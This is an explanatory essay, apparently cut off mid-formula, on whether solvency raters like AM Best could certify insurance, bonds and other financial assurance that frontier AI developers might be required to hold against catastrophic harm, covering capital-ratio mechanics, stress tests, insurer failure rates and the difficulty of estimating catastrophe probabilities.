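# Whether private solvency raters could certify financial assurance against AI catastrophe

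## What would a private rater be asked to certify?

Financial assurance is money, collateral or a third party's guarantee that a company arranges in advance to pay for harm it may cause. It is meant to let victims, or the public body left with the clean-up, collect even if the company has gone bankrupt. Governments have long required it of businesses that can cause more damage than they can pay for, such as mines, oil wells and nuclear power plants. Some legal scholars now propose requiring it of frontier AI developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

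Under such a law, somebody has to judge whether the assurance is good enough. A government department could do this itself or rely on solvency raters, private agencies that publish opinions on whether an insurer or other guarantor can meet its obligations. The guarantor is whoever must pay if the developer does not. One of the best-known raters is AM Best, an American agency that specialises in insurers. It studies balance sheets, unlike the private verifiers of AI safety that some bills would license.

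*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes that legislators require the leading developers to buy liability insurance for a short list of catastrophic risks, with policy limits of about $2 billion or more. Only insurers with a high financial strength rating, which measures their ability to pay policyholders, would qualify. Trout suggests a rating of A or better from AM Best. A private company's rating would then determine whether a guarantee counted in law. Trout worries that without a minimum rating, insurers could compete to underprice a risk that nobody can yet measure, but does not expect the effect to be large, since weakly rated insurers may prefer to stay out of such a new market.

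### The judgment-proof problem

A company that owes $100 billion and owns $10 billion can pay only $10 billion, whatever a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a party "judgment proof" if it cannot pay the full amount for which a court has found it liable. In his simple model of accidents, injurers whose assets fall short of the harm take too little care and have less reason to buy liability insurance.

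Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with $10 billion to lose runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and that a safety measure would halve the risk. The measure would save society as a whole 0.5% of $100 billion, or $500 million a year, but it would save the developer only 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. If the measure costs $200 million a year, it is worthwhile for society but not for the developer, which has only as much incentive to take care as it would if the harm were $10 billion.

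Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, *H* the harm and *A* the developer's assets. The best *x* for society minimises *x* + *p(x)H*. The developer instead minimises *x* + *p(x)A*, and since *A* is here a tenth of *H*, it spends much too little. It has even less incentive to pay for measures that limit the size of an accident than for measures that make one less likely. A containment system that cut the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion would also save society $500 million a year on average, but it would save the developer nothing, because the developer would lose its whole $10 billion either way.

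The theory has a complication, which Trout credits to the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a company goes bankrupt, it would have lost the money it spent on care anyway, so care comes at a discount, and in principle a poor company could even take too much of it. But the discount roughly equals the probability of the accident, or one cent on the dollar in the example, so it hardly matters for rare catastrophes.

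In the same example, voluntary insurance will not solve the problem. Full cover for the $100 billion harm would cost at least $1 billion a year, the average annual claim. An uninsured developer would lose only $100 million a year on average, because it can lose no more than $10 billion. To insure fully, it would have to pay at least ten times its own expected loss, mostly for other people's benefit. This is the argument for compulsion. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, examined requiring companies to hold a minimum amount of assets and requiring them to buy insurance. Both requirements can lead companies to take more care, but they can also exclude companies that have few assets but whose activity is worthwhile. Compulsory insurance also strengthens the incentive to take care only if the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, and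 weakens it otherwise.

Whether an AI developer is judgment-proof depends on the size of the liability. Trout considered which developers could have paid $20 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because after a disaster they might raise new money or their investors might pull out. Anthropic's finances have changed considerably since then. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus for the company's planned share sale, that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. A company with that much money would be hurt by a $20 billion judgment but would survive it, while a $500 billion judgment would leave most victims unpaid.

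### The forms assurance can take

Ordinary liability insurance is the most familiar kind of assurance. The table lists seven others and what victims would rely on in each case.

| Form | How it works | What victims rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Surety bond | A third party, the surety, promises to pay or perform if the developer fails to. It can then pursue the developer for the money. | The surety's solvency |
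| Letter of credit | A bank undertakes to pay a named beneficiary who presents the documents that the letter specifies. | The bank's solvency |
| Captive insurer | The developer owns an insurance company that insures the developer. | The capital inside the captive |
| Mutual insurer | The policyholders own the insurer. Developers could set one up together; a group captive is one form. | The members' pooled capital, plus anything more they must contribute |
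| Catastrophe bond | Investors put up principal, held as collateral, and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. The contract condition that releases the money is the trigger. | The collateral and the wording of the trigger |
| Escrow | The developer deposits money with an independent holder, who may release it only on agreed conditions. | The deposit |
| Self-bond | The developer gives its own promise to pay, and the regulator accepts it without collateral because the company's finances pass a test. | The developer itself |

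A self-bond is assurance in little more than name. If the developer fails, the promise fails with it.

### Four meanings of "adequate"

A developer might, for example, have to show that it could pay $20 billion. Trout uses this figure as the rough limit of commercial insurance, not as an estimate of the damage an AI system could do. The largest single property and casualty policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, but Trout estimates that none has assembled more than $20 billion in total coverage. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, so a $20 billion loss would consume less than 2% of it. Trout therefore thinks insurers could feasibly cover all or a large part of that sum.

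Suppose the developer sends the regulator insurance policies, bonds and account statements with a total face value of $20 billion, and a private agency certifies them as adequate. "Adequate" could mean at least four things.

A rating could certify that a $20 billion guarantee is large enough. The agency would then have to estimate how much damage an AI catastrophe might cause and how much of it a court would hold the developer liable for. An insurer's accounts contain neither estimate. If the harm came to $100 billion, a $20 billion guarantee would cover only a fifth of victims' losses, even if it paid in full.

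A rater could be asked to certify that the money exists and that the developer cannot get at it. This is a matter of custody, which covers who holds title, whether a lender has a prior claim, and whose signature releases the funds. Auditors and trustees do this work, and it is needed even when the developer is wealthy. Anthropic raised its $131 billion in order to spend it. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and if Anthropic failed, its suppliers might well compete with the victims for whatever money was left. A high share valuation offers even less assurance. Trout points out that the assets of AI start-ups are largely algorithms, brand and know-how, which fetch little in a bankruptcy, along with staff who can leave for a competitor. An accident big enough to call on those assets would probably also destroy much of their value.

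Third, a rater could be asked to certify that the guarantor would still be solvent after the catastrophe. This is close to a solvency rater's usual work of judging whether insurers can pay, but a financial strength rating covers an insurer's obligations in general, across good years and bad, whereas the regulator cares about its ability to pay after one extreme event. Suppose an insurer would fail on average once in a thousand years, and the cause would be the AI catastrophe it has insured. A rater could be right to give it a top grade, and the guarantee would still fail the only time it was needed. Financiers call this wrong-way risk, meaning that the guarantor weakens in the same event that makes its guarantee due. Insurers are aware of the danger. The news report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber risk at the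 insurance broker Aon, as saying that insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk".

Finally, a certificate could mean that the contract would pay for this particular event, which a lawyer would have to judge from the policy's wording. Trout considers it almost certain that developers' existing policies exclude losses from war-like acts, from nuclear or radiological harm and from the failure of critical infrastructure. A fair part of what people mean by an AI catastrophe falls under these exclusions. Policies also cap the payment for any single underlying error. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim suffers a data breach that leads to 50 lawsuits, and the insurer owes $5 million in total because all 50 arise from one breach. An insurer with a top rating can refuse a claim on grounds like these and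 keep its rating, because refusing claims, if anything, improves its solvency.

So a solvency rating is mainly evidence about whether the guarantor would survive, and only partial evidence of that. When there is no guarantor, as with cash in escrow, the rater has little to rate beyond the institution that holds the deposit. For a self-bond, the relevant rating would be the developer's credit rating, which assesses its ability to repay its debts.

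A law could still use ratings. Under Trout's mandate, a rating would only have to certify solvency, because the statute would settle most of the other questions. It would fix the amount of assurance, forbid the usual exclusions and bar pure captives, which insure only their own parent. Relying on ratings would be a problem under a looser law that required "adequate" assurance and accepted an A grade as proof of it.

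Trout also wants insurers to act as private regulators that inspect developers, charge careless ones more and pay for safety research. No solvency rating measures this. A captive might be able to pay every claim and still do none of it, since it answers to the company it insures. Trout would also reject a simple minimum-asset rule, because holding enough assets does not ensure this oversight. A well-funded captive is acceptable to a legislator who wants only to see victims paid, but not to one who also wants independent oversight. A rater's certificate would not show whether an insurer provides that oversight.

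### The cover developers can buy now

When Trout made the proposal, no law required frontier developers to insure against catastrophe. Trout cites two 2025 state measures, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE bill, as signs that legislators take the risk seriously. Both concerned publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, and neither required developers to hold financial assurance. The closest working precedent is American nuclear power. Nuclear operators must carry liability insurance, and a single specialised body, American Nuclear Insurers, has a monopoly on part of the compulsory cover and maintains a high financial strength rating.

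Developers have voluntarily bought far less cover than the illustrative $20 billion. According to press reports in October 2025, OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, or 1.5% of that sum. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites another person familiar with the policy who said the true amount was much lower, though everyone the reporters spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible cost of several multibillion-dollar lawsuits. Kalinich said in the same report that the insurance sector did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide AI models. Semafor, reporting on the same discussions, compared the situation to the 2010s, when insurers lost heavily on cyber risks they had no history to price, then adapted by raising premiums and narrowing cover.

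Ordinary legal claims have already exceeded these sums. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, which EconoFact describes as the largest copyright settlement in history. That is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of it.

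As losses from AI mounted in 2025, Trout saw more general insurers write AI exclusions into their policies. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four policy interventions to help a robust insurance market develop. In a blog post about the new market, however, Trout lists several specialist start-ups that help insurers to price AI risk or offer dedicated cover, including Armilla AI, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. Trout works for the last of these, but finished the research behind the mandate proposal before joining it.

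Trout's conversations with insurers suggest that, under a mandate, a few large insurers might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the policy limit. Typical cyber insurance costs between 0.05% and 0.5%. Trout expects that nobody would sell cover much beyond $500 million, which is far below the $20 billion figure. Insurers can carry $20 billion for risks they know well, such as airliners and reactors, but AI has almost no record of claims. At 6% to 10%, a $20 billion policy would cost between $1.2 billion and $2 billion a year, if anyone offered it.

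Anthropic made much the same point in the prospectus it published on October 26, 2026, which warned that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also said that its present policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Sellers adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses with no upper limit.

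Lawyers write the risk section of a prospectus to protect the company from later lawsuits, so they have little reason to leave out a possible risk. Still, the warning agrees with what the insurance industry has said about itself. Anthropic also said that insurers might lack the expertise as well as the capacity to cover such an incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If an insurer cannot estimate what it might have to pay, a rater that works from the insurer's figures will struggle to judge whether the insurer has enough capital.

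If a law required $20 billion of cover today, few established insurers would therefore sell it. Trout proposes encouraging the developers to found a mutual and, if they fail to agree on one, forcing insurers into a joint association that must offer the cover. If the developers founded a mutual, the rater would have to grade a new company with no claims history, owned by a few members who all face the same technological risk.

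## How do rating agencies judge whether an insurer can pay?

AM Best's method works best for insurers with years of accounts and claims behind them, so a mutual founded by a few AI developers would be an odd case. Stark (2023) writes in *AM Best's Captive Rating Process* that a rating starts with an in-depth meeting between the agency's analysts and the insurer's managers. The analysts then work from annual and quarterly statements, public industry data and confidential material from the company. According to Feldblum (2021), in *Rating Agencies*, the meetings cover matters that analysts cannot get from public data, such as the group's structure and how much debt it carries. AM Best assesses the company in four areas, which it calls building blocks, and a committee votes on the rating.

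### One insurer's passage through the process

Draghi, Marks and colleagues, all directors at AM Best, took an invented insurer through each block in *Mock Rating Committee* (2024), a demonstration for a conference audience. The insurer, Waystar Property & Casualty, sells mostly car and home insurance. It came before the committee with a credit rating of "a", which corresponds to a financial strength rating of A in AM Best's conversion table.

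The first block is the balance sheet. Waystar's capital ratio, explained below, was 41.4 at the most demanding level, well above the 25 needed for the top assessment, "strongest". Analysts also look at liquidity, investments, reinsurance (the insurance that insurers buy for themselves) and reserves, the money set aside for claims that have already arisen. They counted Waystar's reserves as a strength, although these had proved too small in both of the last two years, after nine years of proving too large. They were more concerned about Waystar's owner, a heavily indebted holding company that was controlled by private equity firms and serviced its debts with dividends from the insurer. Because of this, they lowered the assessment to "very strong" and set the starting point for the rating at a-, one notch below Waystar's existing rating.

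The other blocks move the rating up or down from there. Operating performance can add two notches or remove three. Waystar had been getting one extra notch for it, which kept its rating at "a". But its combined ratio (claims and expenses as a percentage of premiums) had risen from 81.6 in 2017 to 118.1 in 2023, meaning it was paying out more than it collected in premiums, so the analysts recommended withdrawing the notch. Business profile can move the rating two notches either way. The analysts left it neutral, even though about 70% of Waystar's business was in personal car and home policies and bad weather could hit much of it at once.

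Risk management can add only one notch to an insurer's rating but can remove up to four. The analysts called Waystar's "appropriate", which left its rating unchanged. They graded four parts of its risk management framework "developed". They gave only "evolving" to a fifth, its handling of stress tests and of risks that models do not capture, which is the skill an insurer of AI catastrophes would need most.

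A real rating committee needs at least six voting members, two of them directors or more senior. Voters must have six months' experience and no conflict of interest, and a simple majority decides. In the demonstration, all five presenters voted for a-, though two wanted a negative outlook, which warns that the rating might fall further. A credit rating of a- converts to a financial strength rating of A-. Trout's proposed mandate would require A or better, so Waystar would no longer be allowed to insure an AI developer because of its losses on car and home insurance.

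Waystar also had a new sister company with $50 million of capital, whose managers hoped to share the group's rating. The parent had guaranteed the new company, but the guarantee excluded claims left over after the company stopped selling policies, and the parent could end it with less than 12 months' notice. The presenters gave the company one notch for its parent's support and arrived at bbb+, equivalent to a financial strength rating of B++. So rating analysts do read the terms of a guarantee when an insurer's own strength depends on it.

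When AM Best discusses a rating in public, it usually publishes the rating with an outlook and reasons. AM Best (2025), for example, warns in its credit report on Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan that a weaker balance sheet could lower the rating. The agency can also issue a rating privately, according to its regulatory disclosure *Formulario NRSRO*, so a law would have to require a public one. Analysts stay in contact with the company afterwards. In *Open Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Risk-Sharing Mechanisms*, AM Best's presentation to a US Treasury committee, Holzberger and Lagomarsino (2024) call this continuing dialogue the foundation of the process.

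AM Best states in the legal notice at the end of both presentations that it does not audit the information it receives and that its ratings are opinions. It also disclaims any view on "the suitability of any particular financial obligation for a specific purpose". A regulator who treated an A rating as proof of adequate assurance would therefore be relying on it for a judgment that AM Best says it does not make.

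### The capital ratio and a single AI policy

The number at the centre of the balance-sheet block is Best's Capital Adequacy Ratio, or BCAR:

BCAR = (available capital − net required capital) ÷ available capital × 100

Available capital is the insurer's reported capital with adjustments. Net required capital is an estimate of what the insurer could lose in a very bad year. AM Best computes the ratio at confidence levels of 95%, 99%, 99.5% and 99.6%. At 99.6%, required capital should cover losses in all but one year in 250. Statisticians call such a threshold value at risk.

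Gillard (2017), in *Best's Credit Rating Methodology & Stochastic Based BCAR*, gives the formula for required capital:

√[B1² + B2² + B3² + (0.5 × B4)² + (0.5 × B4 + B5)² + B6² + B8²] + B7

B1 is the charge for bonds and similar assets, B2 for shares, B3 for interest rates, B4 for credit risk (including reinsurers that fail to pay), B5 for reserves, B6 for the risk of underpricing next year's policies, B7 for business risk and B8 for catastrophe. Taking the square root of the sum of squares gives a smaller total than adding the charges, which reflects that independent risks seldom all turn out badly in the same year.

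Suppose an insurer has $2.0 billion of available capital and needs $1.4 billion at the 99.6% level. Its ratio is (2.0 − 1.4) ÷ 2.0 × 100 = 30, which is high enough to be rated "strongest". The insurer then sells a developer one AI policy and keeps all the risk. The policy pays either nothing or $5 billion, a quarter of the illustrative $20 billion.

If the chance of a claim is 0.3% a year, 99.7% of years bring no claim, so the loss on this policy at the 99.6% level is zero and the ratio stays at 30. If the chance is 0.5%, only 99.5% of years bring no claim, so the loss at the 99.6% level is the full $5 billion. If B7 is negligible and the insurer has no other catastrophe exposure, required capital then becomes √(1.4² + 5²), or about $5.2 billion, and the ratio drops to about −160. A claim would ruin the insurer in either case. The cases differ only in how often that would happen, on average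 once in 333 years or once in 200, and AM Best's strictest balance-sheet threshold lies between them, at once in 250 years.

A model that pooled all the insurer's losses, instead of charging for each risk separately, would raise required capital slightly even in the 0.3% case. The AI claim would account for most of the 0.4% of years beyond the threshold, so the threshold for all other losses would be higher. If ordinary losses followed a bell curve centred on zero, required capital would rise to about $1.6 billion and the ratio would fall to about 18. A ratio of 18 is still far too high to indicate that one policy could wipe out the company.

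The bands that AM Best uses to turn scores into assessments give some odd results for this insurer:

| Assessment | Score required | Yearly chance of the $5 billion claim that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Above 25 at 99.6% | Below 0.4% |
| Very strong | Above 10 and up to 25 at 99.6% | None: the score jumps past this band |
| Strong | Up to 10 at 99.6%, above 0 at 99.5% | 0.4% to 0.5% |
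| Adequate | 0 or less at 99.5%, above 0 at 99% | 0.5% to 1% |
| Weak | 0 or less at 99%, above 0 at 95% | 1% to 5% |
| Very weak | 0 or less at 95% | Above 5% |

If the chance of a claim were 0.45%, the insurer would score −160 at one level but still count as "strong" on the score alone. No one can currently measure AI risk nearly precisely enough to tell 0.3% from 0.5%.

Tail value at risk, which averages the losses beyond the threshold, would have reflected the policy's risk. A 0.3% chance of losing $5 billion, averaged over the worst 0.4% of years, comes to $3.75 billion, nearly twice the insurer's capital. Carrier Management (2015) reported that AM Best did much of its early testing with this measure, but the agency decided against it. A vice president of the agency said that many companies found it hard to understand, and that insurers had complained it was "difficult for companies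 to manage down". That complaint is reasonable for a company trying to manage its business by this measure, but less so for victims, who need to know about losses beyond the threshold. Gillard accepts that value at risk gives no information about those losses, which is why AM Best looks at several levels. The agency once planned to look further into the tail for catastrophes but retreated from some of the changes, according to Insurance Insider's *AM Best update reins in plans to lengthen tail risk in BCAR*.

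All this assumes that analysts enter the AI policy as a catastrophe risk. AM Best announced that its 2026 software for the ratio lets users include terrorism and surety losses in the catastrophe charge. If analysts treated the policy as ordinary liability business, the model would charge a percentage of the premium based on the industry's past results. In Gillard's example, a small book of workers' compensation, that percentage is about 46% at the 99.5% level. At the bottom of Trout's price range, a $5 billion policy would cost $300 million a year, so a 46% charge would be about $140 million.

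### How other agencies differ

*Rating Agency Perspectives*, a Society of Actuaries paper on four major agencies, finds that they all consider similar factors, including financial strength, profitability, the business itself and risk management. But each agency has its own criteria, and their capital models can give different results for a rare loss. S&P Global Ratings (2023) tests individual risks at confidence levels of 99.5%, 99.8%, 99.95% and 99.99%. If its analysts modelled the AI policy as a separate risk, a claim with a 0.3% yearly chance would appear only at the 99.8% level and above. S&P also usually projects an insurer's finances for the current year and the next two, then considers whether a parent or government would support it (*How We Rate Insurers*, 2019).

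Moody's scores insurers on a weighted scorecard, which its committees can depart from. Fitch Ratings' *Insurance Rating Criteria* defines its financial strength rating as covering the ability to pay claims in full and on time, and the timing would matter to victims who needed money quickly. KBRA's *Insurer & Insurance Holding Company Global Rating Methodology* defines the equivalent rating as an opinion on how likely an insurer is to meet its obligations to policyholders. Demotech mainly rates smaller regional insurers, many of which sell the home insurance that mortgage lenders require. A law that accepted a good rating from any of these agencies would accept several different tests.

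### What stress tests and judgment add

AM Best does calculate the ratio at 99.8%, where the 0.3% policy would appear, but Gillard explains that this figure counts only towards the risk-management block. A sample insurer in both AM Best presentations scores 18.5 at 99.6% and −11.1 at 99.8%, but its capital still falls in the "very strong" band. The committee could deduct notches for risk management because of the low score if it judged that the insurer's managers had not prepared for such a loss.

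The agency also runs stress tests. For natural disasters, analysts subtract the after-tax cost of a 1-in-100-year event from the insurer's capital, increase its reserves and its reliance on reinsurers to reflect the unpaid claims, and recalculate the ratio. In Holzberger and Lagomarsino's example, the sample insurer's ratio at the 99.6% level fell from 18.5 to −11.5 under stress. Under the rules in Gillard's slides, the insurer would keep its "very strong" assessment because its stressed ratio at 99% was still positive. If it could not easily raise new capital, it would also need a positive ratio at 99.5%, and it would narrowly fail with −0.2. The stress test would not capture a loss on the AI policy, because that loss is rarer than a 1-in-100-year event.

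Terrorism is a closer comparison, since past losses offer little guide to the next attack. AM Best assumes a 10% yearly chance of a large attack and divides it among three tiers of American cities, with 6% for the most exposed. Analysts multiply each tier's probability by the number of large exposures there and by the size of the largest. For one $5 billion AI policy at the 6% rate, this method would deduct $300 million from the insurer's capital, although the actual claim could only be zero or $5 billion. Analysts also count the places where an attack could cost the insurer more than a fifth of its capital, and an insurer with only one such place would pass, however large the loss. AM Best designed the test for insurers covering property in many cities and is unlikely to apply it unchanged to AI. Still, a probability that the agency assumes can determine how much capital an insurer needs.

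For cyber catastrophes, AM Best asks insurers about specific scenarios as well as modelled losses. This is the most promising approach for AI, because an analyst can assume the disaster has happened and work out how much capital remains. In the example, a $5 billion claim against $2.0 billion of capital leaves a $3 billion shortfall, however likely or unlikely the claim is. The analyst does not need to know how much damage the AI system did, since the policy limit caps the claim. A sensible committee would probably refuse a high rating until the insurer had cut the limit or bought reinsurance. Scenarios are harder to set for losses that one AI failure might spread across thousands of other policies, many written before insurers considered AI risks.

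AM Best bases its charge for unpaid reinsurance on simulations of 20 reinsurers. Gillard notes that the charge does not account for an insurer's dependence on just a few reinsurers, which analysts consider separately. The model also treats catastrophe losses as independent of all other losses. If an AI disaster also caused a stock market crash, and the insurer lost its $1.4 billion and the $5 billion in the same year, required capital would be $6.4 billion and the ratio would be −220.

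Rating committees sometimes depart from the score. AM Best's *Strong Annuity Market Growth Shifting Life/Annuity Insurers' Risk Profiles* acknowledges that life insurers' capital ratios do not always match the final balance-sheet assessment. Whether a committee would catch the AI policy therefore depends on whether a member thinks to ask about it.

### How often rated insurers have failed

AM Best counts an insurer as impaired when a public court order, or its equivalent abroad, places it in conservation, rehabilitation or insolvent liquidation. *Best's Impairment Rate and Rating Transition Study* (2026), its latest study of American insurers, covers 48 one-year periods from the end of 1977 to the end of 2025 and found no impairments among rated insurers in 2025. The rates below come from the study's 2015 edition and a 2024 commentary in which AM Best compared the periods before and after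 2001.

| Financial strength rating | Years studied | Failure within | Share of insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | 1977–2001 | 10 years | 2.6% |
| A or above | 1977–2001 | 15 years | 3.9% |
| A or above | 2001–2023 | 10 years | 0.2% |
| A or above | 2001–2023 | 15 years | 0.3% |
| B+ or above | 1977–2014 | 1 year | 0.22% |
| B or below | 1977–2014 | 1 year | 3.79% |

The ratings separate strong insurers from weak ones. Insurers rated B or below failed about 17 times as often in a given year as those rated B+ or above. AM Best attributes the improvement since 2001 to federal regulation, state insurance commissioners' guidelines and its own better methods.

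Some failures are missing from the figures, though. Carrier Management (2023) reported on an edition that covered 5,323 rated companies up to 2022, of which 752 had become impaired. Excluding those that failed after AM Best stopped rating them cut the count by nearly a third, to 516. The 2024 edition of AM Best's *Best's Impairment Rate and Rating Transition Study* dropped the larger count. The smaller count is a reasonable measure of current ratings, but a regulator would also want to know about the excluded companies, because an AI policy might have to pay years after the regulator accepted it, when the insurer could no longer be rated.

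Insurer failures also cluster in time. Insurance Journal's *Best's 34-Year P/C Insolvency Study Finds Industry Remarkably Resilient* (2004) put the yearly failure rate for property and casualty insurers at about one in 200 in calm periods and one in 50 in hard ones.

Reliance Insurance, a large Philadelphia company, shows how quickly a good rating can go out of date. AM Best rated it A- until June 2000. Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner took control of it in May 2001, and a court ordered its liquidation that October, 16 months after the downgrade. Reliance had sold cover too cheaply and reserved too little for claims that take years to settle, including workers' compensation, while its parent company was deep in debt. The A- did not reflect how serious these problems were. The downgrade made them worse, because many commercial customers and brokers would not deal with an insurer rated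 below A-. One-year failure rates make a rater look more accurate in such a case, because they count the failure against the insurer's rating at the start of the year instead of the higher rating it held a few months earlier.

An insurer that sold the $5 billion AI policy would have a 0.3% chance of ruin each year, which adds up to 4.4% over 15 years. That is nearly 15 times the recent failure rate for insurers rated A or above, yet the insurer's capital score would still be in the top band.

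Most of the insurers in AM Best's figures are more like Waystar. They sell many policies against risks with long histories, and they receive claims every year. When Waystar's claims rose, its managers could see the problem and raise prices. An insurer of AI catastrophes might collect premiums for decades without learning whether they were high enough, then face one claim larger than its capital. The closest comparison is probably small home insurers whose customers all live in the path of the same storms. Natural catastrophes ruined 22 American insurers in the five years to 2025. Nearly all the insurers ruined this way since 2012 had either left AM Best's rating process beforehand or never entered it, so the low failure rates of rated insurers are weak evidence about companies exposed to such large, concentrated losses.

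## Can anyone say how much money an AI catastrophe would require?

A rating committee can work out what a $5 billion claim would do to an insurer because the policy limit caps the claim, but somebody else has to choose the limit. A company that voluntarily buys insurance with too low a limit mostly hurts itself, but when the law requires a developer to buy cover, too low a limit leaves victims without full compensation. So a regulator needs some estimate of what a developer might owe.

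### What the estimate needs

The regulator would have to list the ways a catastrophe could happen. For each one, it would need to find the yearly probability, the damage, and the share of the damage for which courts would hold the developer liable. The table uses invented figures for one developer.

| Scenario | Yearly probability | Damage | Developer's share | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals use the model in a large cyberattack | 1% | $10 billion | 50% | $5 billion |
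| A failure of the model shuts down a power grid | 0.3% | $50 billion | 40% | $20 billion |
| The model helps someone to release a pathogen | 0.1% | $1 trillion | 20% | $200 billion |

Multiplying each probability by its liability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $310 million a year. The pathogen is the least likely of the three but accounts for almost two-thirds of that sum.

An insurer needs the expected loss to set a premium. A regulator deciding how much assurance to require must also choose how often to tolerate a shortfall. Suppose it accepts a shortfall in one year in 200 (0.5%), and at most one of these disasters happens in a year. The two larger disasters have a combined probability of 0.4%, so $5 billion is enough. If the true probability of the grid failure were 0.6% instead of 0.3%, the developer would need $20 billion. If the pathogen's probability were 0.6%,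 the developer would need $200 billion. An error of half a percentage point in one probability can therefore change the answer fortyfold.

The developer's share is hard to estimate too. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the insurance market for AI agents, with contributions from insurers, brokers and AI researchers. It describes a disaster that does about $100 billion of direct damage, sets off an economic slowdown and costs the United States several trillion dollars of output over five years. American courts generally refuse damages to people who have suffered only financial loss, so the developer would probably not have to pay for most of the slowdown. A court might also divide the $100 billion between the developer, the company that deployed the model and whoever misused it. The developer would owe $20 billion, as in the running illustration,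 if its share were one-fifth, and $100 billion if it were liable for all the direct damage.

Estimates of the losses from a cyber catastrophe depend heavily on which losses are counted. Of the seven estimates Trout collected, two put insured losses in the United States at $23.8 billion and $30 billion, and two put the country's total economic losses over five years at $1,024 billion and $1,100 billion. The estimates within each pair roughly agree, but the total losses are about 40 times as high as the insured ones. Nobody has been able to check any of these figures against a real event of that size. The costliest cyberattack that Trout mentions, NotPetya in 2017, cost insurers $3 billion.

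The regulator would also need to know whether several developers might owe damages in the same year. Suppose five developers each have a 0.4% yearly chance of owing $20 billion. If the risks are independent, two or more of them will owe it in the same year only about once in 6,300 years, and a shared fund of $20 billion would nearly always be enough. If every such disaster would come from a flaw that all five share, they would together owe $100 billion once in 250 years. Real developers' risks are somewhere in between, since they train similar models with similar methods.

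One developer's failure could produce many claims. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, three companies provide the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so a defect in one company's model could hit thousands of insured businesses at once. The insurer that guaranteed the developer might also have sold policies to many of those businesses, and would have to pay on both the guarantee and the policies.

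### What event-free years can prove

Insurers usually estimate probabilities from past claims, but no frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. That is some evidence that the risk is low, though it is unclear how much.

Suppose that five developers have each operated for ten years without a catastrophe, which gives 50 developer-years. (This is generous, since Anthropic was founded only in 2021.) If each developer has the same yearly probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the years are independent, the chance of 50 event-free years is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%. At 95% confidence, this record rules out only yearly risks above about 6%. It is compatible with every probability in the table above, and with a developer causing a catastrophe once every 20 years on average.

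The developers would need 3 ÷ 0.005, or 600, event-free developer-years to support a claim that the risk is below 1 in 200, which would take five developers 120 years. Supporting the 1-in-250 level in AM Best's capital ratio would take them 150 years. If the developers' risks come mostly from common causes, the 50 developer-years provide little more evidence than ten independent years, which rule out only risks above about 26%.

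A regulator with some prior knowledge could use the record differently, but would not learn much more from it. Suppose the regulator thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Fifty event-free years would happen 61% of the time at the higher risk and 95% of the time at the lower one, so after seeing them the regulator should be 61% confident in the lower figure, up from 50%. That is little help in choosing between two figures that imply a tenfold difference in expected cost.

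The 600 years would also have to be comparable with one another. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measure the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. A year in which the earlier models caused no disaster is weak evidence about the later ones.

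Suppose a regulator therefore counts each year of evidence as half as informative as the year after it. The latest year counts as one, the year before as a half, the one before that as a quarter, and so on, so the total never reaches two. Five developers could then never accumulate ten developer-years' worth of evidence, however long they waited. Trout and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without this calculation. Insurers normally enter a new market with low coverage limits and raise them as claims data come in, but the researchers expect this to fail for frontier AI because the data will always describe systems that developers have already replaced.

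### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

If the past cannot supply the numbers, experts might. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think the difficulty begins before anyone reaches the probabilities, because analysts cannot list everything that could go wrong. They sort catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Their starting point is a standard insurance model in which total losses up to time *t* are

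*X(t)* = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ,

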